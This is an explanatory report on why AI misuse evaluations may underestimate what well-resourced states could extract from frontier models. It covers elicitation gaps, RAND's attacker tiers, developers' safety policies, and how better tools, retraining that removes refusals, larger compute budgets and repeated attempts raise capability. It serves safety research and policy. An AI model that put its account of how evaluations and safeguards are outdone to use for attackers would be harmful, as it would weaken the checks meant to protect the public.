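# State Actors and the Limits of AI Misuse Evaluations

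## What a misuse evaluation shows, and the argument about state actors

A misuse evaluation is a test of whether a person or group could use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause serious harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes also run some. The tests focus mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on cyberattacks.

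*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that twelve developers had published frontier safety policies as of April 2026. These policies consist of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has crossed a stated capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model. If the tests don't show this, the developer may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This conclusion, called a rule-out, can be a major part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

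A lone amateur and a government weapons programme will not get the same things out of the same model. Testers can probably do whatever the amateur could, but the government programme is harder to imitate. A well-resourced state actor is a state body, or a group it directs, that can put large budgets, many specialists, years of work and state powers into one operation. It may have more money, time and secret knowledge than any tester. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned that worry into an argument about how strong a conclusion an evaluation can support.

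### How an evaluation runs

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by the same two researchers, breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Testers begin with threat modelling, listing the ways someone could do harm with the model's help. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous ones, because no responsible laboratory would build a weapon to test a model. The third step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts to get the model to perform those tasks as well as it can. Finally, they compare its performance with a threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer takes some action, such as halting the release until it has dealt with the risk.

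The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large developers, gives an example from biology. Suppose experts think that a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from making a biological weapon. Testers can have novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help and compare their performance with a trained expert's. If the novices stay well below the expert, testers take that as evidence that lack of skill is still an obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum also describes models with fewer safety restrictions that developers keep for testing only, because safety training masks capabilities that even a modest attacker could recover with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) or some basic retraining. Evaluator-only access is access that testers have and ordinary users lack, and the argument about states depends heavily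 on it.

Thresholds vary between developers. Anthropic has one, CB-1, for capabilities relating to known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 but below CB-2.

Most of the evidence comes from three methods. Automated tests give the model questions or multi-step computer tasks and score the results with little human labour. Zhang describes one with 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on the practical knowledge used in a virology laboratory. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for dangerous abilities. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, to measure how much it adds to what they can achieve. Zhang reports that in one trial from March 2026, novices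 with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. Developers often combine the methods. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists all three, and some of the red-teaming was done with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

### A model in whose hands?

These methods measure a model, sometimes together with the people who happened to take part in the test. The danger comes from a particular actor using a model, and it is easy to mistake a measurement of the model for a measurement of that danger.

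*FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. The adversary in *FUSE* has general scientific literacy, no specialist knowledge, no laboratory, and access to the model only through a commercial interface. A low score indicates that the model gives such a person little help toward misuse, but it has no direct bearing on a ministry with its own laboratories and specialists.

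Even small design choices involve an assumption about the attacker. For example, testers can count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred, and Zhang asks which better reflects the time and money a given actor could spend.

A stronger actor does not always gain more from a model. A novice may learn a lot from explanations that a state's scientists would find elementary, while those scientists may be able to use help that the novice could not recognise as useful. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. That judgment does not cover what the model offers actors who already have the ability. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, though less confidently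 than it had placed earlier models. It still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Such actors need not be states, but a model can apparently stay below the threshold and still give its strongest users a good deal of help.

### Why failure proves less than success

When a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, it has shown that it has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound, since the model may be capable of more. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has been good enough. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark and 71% once other researchers gave it better tools.

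Few people in the field dispute the general point. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants, concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, also advises caution about negative results. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told the House of Commons in Ottawa in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

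Barnett and Thiergart think that an evaluation could in principle support a claim that a model is safe against misuse by human attackers, because testers only have to discover what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Let T be the best performance the testers get from the model, A the best an attacker could get, and L the level at which the performance becomes dangerous. If the testers observe that T is below L, they can conclude that A is also below L, provided A is no greater than T. When A is greater than T, the difference between them is the elicitation gap, and a model can pass the test by a wide margin even though an attacker could get it past L.

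### The argument, premise by premise

For states, the reasoning of Barnett and Thiergart comes to this:

1. A misuse evaluation gives reassurance about an attacker only if the testers match or beat that attacker at finding the model's dangerous uses.
2. A state may have more resources and more specialised expertise than the testers.
3. How far a state's abilities extend is classified, and public information allows only limited inferences about it.
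4. So the testers' failure to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence about what a state could do with the model.

Europe already has a written standard that testers should keep up with attackers. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers who sign must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Microsoft makes a similar commitment in its own policy, which is to extrapolate from the resources it spends on elicitation to those the relevant attackers would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave that wording 75% and asked for more detail on the resources Microsoft assumes those attackers have. Without that detail, nobody can check whether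 Microsoft has kept its commitment.

Barnett and Thiergart want testers who are better than attackers, not just as good. One argument for this stricter standard is that testers have to find every route that works, while an attacker needs only one, so testers of equal skill will sometimes miss the route an attacker finds.

Evaluators' most obvious advantage over attackers is special access to the model. With a version that doesn't refuse requests and the freedom to train it further, a middling team may get more out of the model than a far more skilled attacker who has to work through a monitored interface. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it without supervision. If the developer publishes them, attackers have essentially the same access as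 evaluators. Theft has the same effect, and Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. Evaluators' main advantage is therefore least secure against states, the attackers against whom they most need it.

Barnett and Thiergart claim only that states may outdo testers (their wording is "might not match"), and they offer no measurement of either side. The European Commission's Code gives some sense of what ordinary testing involves. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and three years of relevant work experience can qualify a tester. Large developers may well exceed these minimums, but a state programme can run for years.

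Secrecy plays a different part in the argument. It does not make the gap any wider, but it stops testers from finding out how wide the gap is. If they knew a state's limits, they could set their effort to match, or leave a safety margin of the right size. (The uncertainty runs in both directions, of course: a state may be worse at this than outsiders fear.)

The argument implies a gap in the evidence used to rule out dangerous help to states. It does not imply that any state can get such help from any given model, and a test that does find a dangerous capability is as informative as ever. Anthropic has faced this difficulty in practice. It added a threshold to its safety policy for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes, which committed it to judging whether a model had reached that level. In February 2026, according to Zhang, it acknowledged that it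 could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6. This may not fully confirm the argument, since the doubt may have come from the model's increased capability rather than a belief that a state would outperform the testers.

Barnett and Thiergart also qualify this concern. As long as a model does not significantly exceed human ability, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to spend heavily on eliciting help from the model. A state that employs good chemists, for example, can put them to work. This argument does not fix the evaluation, because A may still be greater than T. It relies on a judgment about what states would bother to do. They say it no longer holds once a model offers a state new abilities or savings that justify the effort, or once a model below human level makes unprecedented attacks possible through automation. Whether present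 models have reached that point depends on evidence about what AI adds to a state's existing means. Barnett and Thiergart also make a prediction, which they call very uncertain, that future models may need less special tooling to perform at their best, which could help testers by making elicitation easier.

### Which assumption a state strains

In the companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities: the threat modelling is complete, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation is adequate. They want regulators to make developers state and justify each one, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

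The argument mentions nation-states only under threat modelling. Testers would have to be confident, and right, that they can find every route to harm that a malicious actor could find, and a state's specialists may know of routes that appear in no published work. Testers cannot write a task for a route they have never thought of. The model then passes because nobody tested it on that route, and neither better prompting nor a longer test would change that.

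The other two assumptions are also weaker when the actor is a state, though Barnett and Thiergart do not spell this out. A proxy task is valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A lack of laboratory skill may stop a novice if the model cannot teach it, but a state can hire people who already have it. Testers therefore cannot infer from the model's failure at that task whether it could help the state with some other part of the work.

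Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption about elicitation may be justifiable for misuse if testers can train the model and use versions without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. A state that obtained the weights would have the same freedom as the testers, and more money and time.

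## Which actors count as well-resourced states, and which ones evaluations assume

A state's advantage in resources over a team of testers depends on which state it is and how badly it wants the result. An intelligence service on a routine assignment has a fraction of the staff and money its government would give it for a national priority. Calling a state "well-resourced" does not establish how large the advantage is, because people also describe terrorist groups that way.

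### RAND's five tiers

The American research organisation RAND (2024) put figures on these differences in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It sorted operations into five tiers of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 for amateur attempts to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reproduced the definitions. The figures are rough upper limits for each tier.

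| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
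| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
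| OC5 | 1,000 people in the same professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, plus the same state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The scale rates operations, so a single agency can appear in more than one tier. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. State powers first appear at OC4, so well-resourced state actors begin roughly there, and OC5 is the clearest case.

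The budgets understate the resources a state can use in an operation. As RAND points out, a state that already has the tools and infrastructure pays much less for another attack than it would if it started from scratch. An intelligence agency can therefore do more with $10 million than a new group could.

RAND knowingly simplified when it combined attackers' funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and access into one ranking. It did so because companies and policymakers needed a way to match stronger protections to stronger attackers. The tiers mark points on a continuum, and each is defined to include every capacity of the tiers below it.

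That works reasonably well for theft, but misuse is a different problem. The professions RAND mentions are those of people who break into organisations, and they include no chemists or biologists. RAND also put insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. They would have little in common as misusers of a model, since a disgruntled AI researcher may be very good at eliciting its capabilities but has no organisation to put the results to use.

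### Six attributes in place of one scale

Zhang rates an attacker separately on six attributes, which he drew from RAND's tiers and from earlier work on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running and altering AI models | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs that go beyond existing methods |
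| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from anything AI provides | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery and innovation |
| Organisational capacity | The structure of the group | One to four people who share all the work | 100 or more people, with institutional memory and parallel projects |
| Operational infrastructure | Physical and digital assets already available | Publicly available resources | Large, specialised facilities |
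| Financial capacity | Money for acquiring more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time for preparation and execution | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang describes two actors who could both be rated "moderately capable" on a single scale but who call for different tests. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone over several months, with access to a shared university laboratory but very little money or experience with AI. The other is a criminal group of five that has more money and better AI skills, wants a quick profit and knows little about its targets. For the researcher, Zhang would use participants who already have expertise and test whether the model helps them plan. For the group, he would test whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

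The actor's assumed prior knowledge also affects how testers should set up a task. Zhang suggests giving the model solutions to the parts of a problem that the actor could solve unaided, so that the model does not fail at a step where the actor would not need help. For a state with its own specialists, testers would have to supply a lot.

Neither of Zhang's examples is a state, and he has less evidence for the higher tiers. He based most of the organisational tiers on a typology of terrorist groups that an earlier researcher had applied to 254 cases, and he found no parallel there for the highest tier. His main source for the financial tiers was a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He calls the tier above $10 million a preliminary attempt.

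The highest tiers also have no upper limit, so a group with 150 members, $15 million and nine months would get the same ratings for organisation, money and time as an OC5 operation with 1,000 specialists, $1 billion and several years. Zhang's attributes are better than RAND's scale for describing the kind of actor testers have in mind, but worse for separating one state operation from another.

### Hard cases

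When an intelligence service hires a contractor to carry out cyberattacks, the operation's tier depends on what the service provides. If it provides only money, ten professionals with a few months and $1 million amount to an OC3 operation. If it also provides legal cover, intercepted communications and tools that the state has developed over many years, the same team's operation is closer to OC4. RAND supports this reading, since it classifies operations by each tier's definition and treats the tier's title as an illustration. Zhang's infrastructure attribute could lead an assessor to underrate the contractor, because he gives higher ratings to actors who control their own facilities and the contractor is using someone else's. The assessor would therefore have to rate the contractor and the service as one actor.

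A small state's weapons programme is harder to classify. A programme with fifty scientists, secure laboratories, government protection and ten years to work would have state powers, as an OC4 actor does, but fewer people, and perhaps none of the hacking skills that RAND's definitions assume. On Zhang's attributes, it would rate near the top for domain knowledge, infrastructure and time, and possibly near the bottom for technical sophistication with AI. Anthropic's category of "moderately resourced" state programmes seems to fit it better than "well-resourced" does. Testers might be much better than such a programme at elicitation but worse at recognising which of the model's answers were useful for a weapon.

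A small or poor state can still run a large cyber operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, or 10% to 20% of its military budget. That is less than the ceiling for a single OC5 operation, but such an operation runs for years, so a government with that budget could probably pay for one if it gave up much of its other cyber work. It would have more trouble acquiring expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

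Some groups outside government can also outspend a routine state operation. According to Zhang, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its chemical weapons programme. This is almost seven times the OC4 budget, although RAND's examples place well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3. The comparison is loose because RAND's budgets cover one operation by attackers who already have their infrastructure. Aum was not a state actor, since it had no legal cover from a government and no state infrastructure, but testers still could not have assumed that they had more money than it did.

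A leading state's routine and top-priority operations both meet the definition, so the difficulty is deciding which to plan for. RAND notes that even the most advanced states seldom run top-priority operations. Testers who could match the work of 100 people over a year might be unable to match that of 1,000 people over several years. A developer that rules out dangerous help to "state actors" should therefore specify whether it means their routine or top-priority operations.

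### Whom developers name in their policies

Few developers are anywhere near that specific. Zhang reviewed the twelve published safety policies as they stood on 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Seven of the policies dated from February 2025 or earlier.

For CBRN weapons, the descriptions begin with people who have little or no expertise. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", G42 to someone with only introductory experience of biology, and OpenAI to novices with a basic technical background. OpenAI also mentions experts, terrorists and "non-state actors". Microsoft considers people with a scientific or technical education as well as experts with doctorates. Magic mentions experts and non-experts but doesn't describe either.

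Meta and Anthropic also consider better-resourced and more skilled actors. Meta's descriptions range from small cells with low or moderate skills to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. The part of Anthropic's policy on novel weapons gives the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and also refers to better-resourced actors. One phrase covers the strongest plausible actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", which could include a government but does not mention one.

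Developers tend to assume more skill for cyberattacks. Amazon assumes an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, OpenAI mentions professional hackers, and Microsoft considers a range of actors up to "a well-resourced and expert actor". Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in Anthropic's policy. Magic gives the most precise description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. This person has the same budget as an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale, but a tenth of the staff.

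Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either type of harm, and xAI offers nothing more specific than "terrorists".

Google DeepMind is the only developer in the survey that names states as attackers. Zhang took "well-resourced state actors" from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025) and listed the phrase under cyberattacks, without the sentence around it. A longer quotation from the same page is about model theft. In it, Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level. The phrase may therefore refer to states that would use the model in an attack, steal it, or both, so it is weak evidence that Google DeepMind tests its models for misuse by states.

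If weaker actors do gain the most from a model, some of these omissions could be deliberate. A survey of policies can also miss attackers a developer considers elsewhere. Anthropic discussed state programmes when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but none of the descriptions Zhang found in version 3.1 of its policy, from April, uses the word "state".

Vague wording is a problem even when developers include strong attackers. RAND applies "well-resourced" to terrorist organisations in a tier with a $1 million budget, but the term would also fit an OC5 operation with $1 billion. Microsoft's promised extrapolation to attackers' resources could therefore vary by a factor of a thousand, depending on which attackers it means.

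The survey does not cover some of the developers whose models a state could use most freely. DeepSeek and MiniMax publish the weights of major models, and neither had published a safety policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, MiniMax had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, while DeepSeek never signed that commitment.

### How an independent grading scored the match

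SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same twelve developers on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a developer shows that its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI received the highest score, 90%, for a detailed account of several elicitation strategies. Anthropic and Microsoft, which both received 75%, acknowledged the need to match attackers and listed some methods but gave no quantities. Five developers received 0%, the score for a policy that doesn't mention the subject.

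The best of these scores are high for this exercise, in which Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and the median was 18%, but they don't show that anyone's testing would match a state's efforts. In its policy, OpenAI aims for the high end of the elicitation it expects from people trying to misuse the model. That standard is demanding if those people include intelligence services, but the attackers Zhang found in the policy are novices, experts, terrorists and professional hackers. A developer could fully meet such a commitment and still fall far short of OC5.

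SaferAI graded what developers had written and could not check whether they tested their models as described or whether their methods worked. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic's 75% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026, so the score does not measure how well the current policy matches elicitation to attackers. Meta issued a new version in April 2026. SaferAI graded the previous version, while Zhang's survey covers the new one.

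A further criterion is whether developers monitor changes in risk outside their own models, which can include changes in what attackers can do. Developers need this information to keep pace with them. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, followed by Meta at 25%. The other ten developers scored 10% or less, and six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 0%.

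## How a state's resources draw more out of a model than an evaluation does

A state that wants more from a model than its testers got can improve the software around the model, train it further, give it more computation for each attempt, make more attempts, or put specialists to work beside it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call improvements of this sort "non-model gains", since none of them requires a better base model. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a developer cannot assume that only another developer could achieve them. (Secret data and equipment can add further gains, but only for the few actors who hold them.)

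### Better tools

Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta published in 2024. Some of its tests measure whether a language model can find and exploit flaws in small programs. Meta's researchers gave each model a program's source code and required an answer in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 0.05 out of 1, and the researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

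Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tests unrealistically hard. They gave the same model space to reason, the kind of tools a human researcher uses to read and run code, and an automatic check on whether an answer worked. The model could now try something, see the result and correct a near miss. They also re-ran Meta's original prompt for comparison, with these average scores:

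| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | 1 attempt | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With the new tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The benchmark gives partial credit, and repeating the original prompt produced only partial solutions. Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at about 0.50, so repetition alone would not have earned full credit. Spending on computing explains little of the improvement, because each attempt with the tools took at most 16 steps. The improvement came mainly from the judgment of professional vulnerability researchers who had been developing their framework for about a year.

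Even one sentence in the prompt could make a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 0.26 over 20 attempts with the tools, and 0.72 once the prompt explained that the task was to find and exploit a flaw. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on a harder class of flaws was smaller than it first appeared. Its score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with the tools and 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the tests had an unintended easy solution. Once they removed it, the score was 0.55.

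These models are long out of date, and every test exercise contained a flaw to find. Glazunov and Brand thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work. The case is still useful because the score rose from almost nothing to full marks without any change to the model.

Evaluators still often use simple tools, sometimes for good reasons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simple set-up in its shorter cyber tests so that it can compare models over time, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. RAND's OC4 tier allows a hundred people for a year on a single operation. A state could put the same effort into building a better set-up, then reuse it on later models.

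Small advantages in many techniques could together let a state draw much more out of a model than an evaluation does. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, gives the example of a test that achieves 95% of the best possible performance on each of nine settings, such as tools and prompting. If the losses multiply, the test captures 63% of what the model could do. At 90% on each setting, it captures 39%. This assumes that the settings are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor call a simplification, since a strong choice on one can make up for a weak choice on another.

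### Further training

Developers who publish a model's weights have often tested only the version they release and reported how often it refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attempted a better test of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it. They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result.

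Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. That budget is at least the $1 million limit for a whole OC3 operation but less than the $10 million limit for OC4. They also assumed that the adversary could not train a model of the same standard from scratch, though some states presumably could. But they gave the adversary the benefit of OpenAI's own best training methods, and few governments are likely to have methods as good.

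Some extra training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests and left its general abilities intact. Its biology scores then rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are unpublished. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests, lower on the other three, and about the same on external tests from the non-profit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

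In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition exercises, and its score on a harder, held-back set improved by less than the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 solved any of five simulated networks without hints. The model mismanaged its time, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are weaknesses in long tasks of any kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach "High", the threshold for serious concern, in either field.

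The study is stronger evidence than a test of the released model would have been, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used basic tools, although other researchers had achieved more with systems that divide work among several agents. They also did not add back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

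Two further limits matter when the attacker is a state. First, the "High" threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, so a model below it could still help a state's specialists. Second, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, so if it had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this method a relative capability assessment, in which a new model counts as acceptable if it is no more capable than an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. Wallace and colleagues tested o3 without refusals in biology, but they did not give it the specialised training they gave gpt-oss.

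### More computation per attempt

Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are the usual measure of how much computation it uses on a task. Testers normally limit tokens, time or cost, and most evaluations report scores at a fixed expenditure, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. These limits can put the model at a disadvantage. The blogger joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that in PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine learning research, people with doctorates did about twice as well as the best agent but had four times as long.

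Until recently, a longer run rarely changed the result, because models lost track of what they were doing. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported that this had changed for cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

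A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation would cover 100,000 runs, and the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation would cover 100 million, though newer models may cost more. AISI says its own costs come from having to run many different tasks several times each. An attacker with one objective could spend the entire budget on it.

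The institute's longest tests are simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

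In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance, but the first solutions to "Cooling Tower" are harder to explain that way.

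No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish the attack with a larger budget. The average number of steps completed was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to keep rising. AISI did not test larger budgets on the range, so it has not established where progress stops or how quickly the rate of full completion would grow.

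From these results, AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. In the ranges, the attacker already has access to the network, no defenders try to stop the attack, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The results therefore do not show that the models could attack a well-defended organisation.

Extra computation has diminishing returns, so a state with 100 times the money gets much less than 100 times the capability. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about four and a half times over that range, and each doubling adds between five and six points. If the trend held, a state that spent 100 times more would add about six and a half doublings and reach roughly 66%, but it would need 5 billion tokens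 per attempt, far more than AISI tried on these tasks.

Other research gives reason to doubt that the trend would hold. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving as the budget grew, but at the largest budgets a longer session improved results more slowly than separate attempts would have. A rich attacker would therefore do better to split the budget among many sessions. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models of every release period it examined. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that limits on time or on the number of steps can produce an apparent plateau, so the tests rather than the models may have caused some of these plateaus.

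Making up for a weaker model also takes a lot of computation. MIRI estimates that an actor whose model was trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation to run it if it is to match the better model. Goemans and colleagues address the related objection that the base model still limits what anyone can do with it. They accept that the best demonstrations have used leading or nearly leading models, but argue that more actors can reach dangerous results as cheaper ways of improving a model spread.

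### More attempts

A test may also miss a capability that appears only occasionally. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 0.5%. Testers who make ten attempts have about a 5% chance of seeing a success, so they will probably record a failure. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model has a 99% chance of at least one success.

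Testers also cannot infer from a short run of failures that a model's success rate per attempt is low. If the true rate were 14%, 20 failures in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, so zero successes in 20 trials excludes only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. A model with a 14% success rate would give an attacker a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. To exclude a rate as low as 0.5%, testers would need about 600 straight failures.

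The same arithmetic supports Barnett and Thiergart's demand that testers outdo attackers. Suppose the testers make exactly as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the attacker could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that limit below 5%, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, testers need about 58,000 runs, which would cost about $580,000 per task at $10 a run. A large developer could afford that for a few important tasks, but not for every task it tests.

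These figures assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. But a model that fails because it lacks a crucial fact will fail every time. A 0.5% average over many tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task in 200 and would never solve any of the others, even with 1,000 attempts at each. Real results probably fall in between. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their gpt-oss results and estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level competition exercises would take 367 attempts per exercise.

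The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. With software this can be simple, because a program can check whether an attempt worked. An attacker with a private copy of the target can also fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced actors may be able to make hundreds of attempts this way, but that the risk of detection would probably deter an attacker on a live system.

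The argument from repeated attempts is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In biology, an attacker may need laboratory work to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, and without that check, repetition may not help much. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, performance did not improve. AISI similarly found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, and that on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. A state can pay for laboratories and staff to do the checking, but running 1,000 experiments costs more than running 1,000 copies of a program.

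### Specialists beside the model

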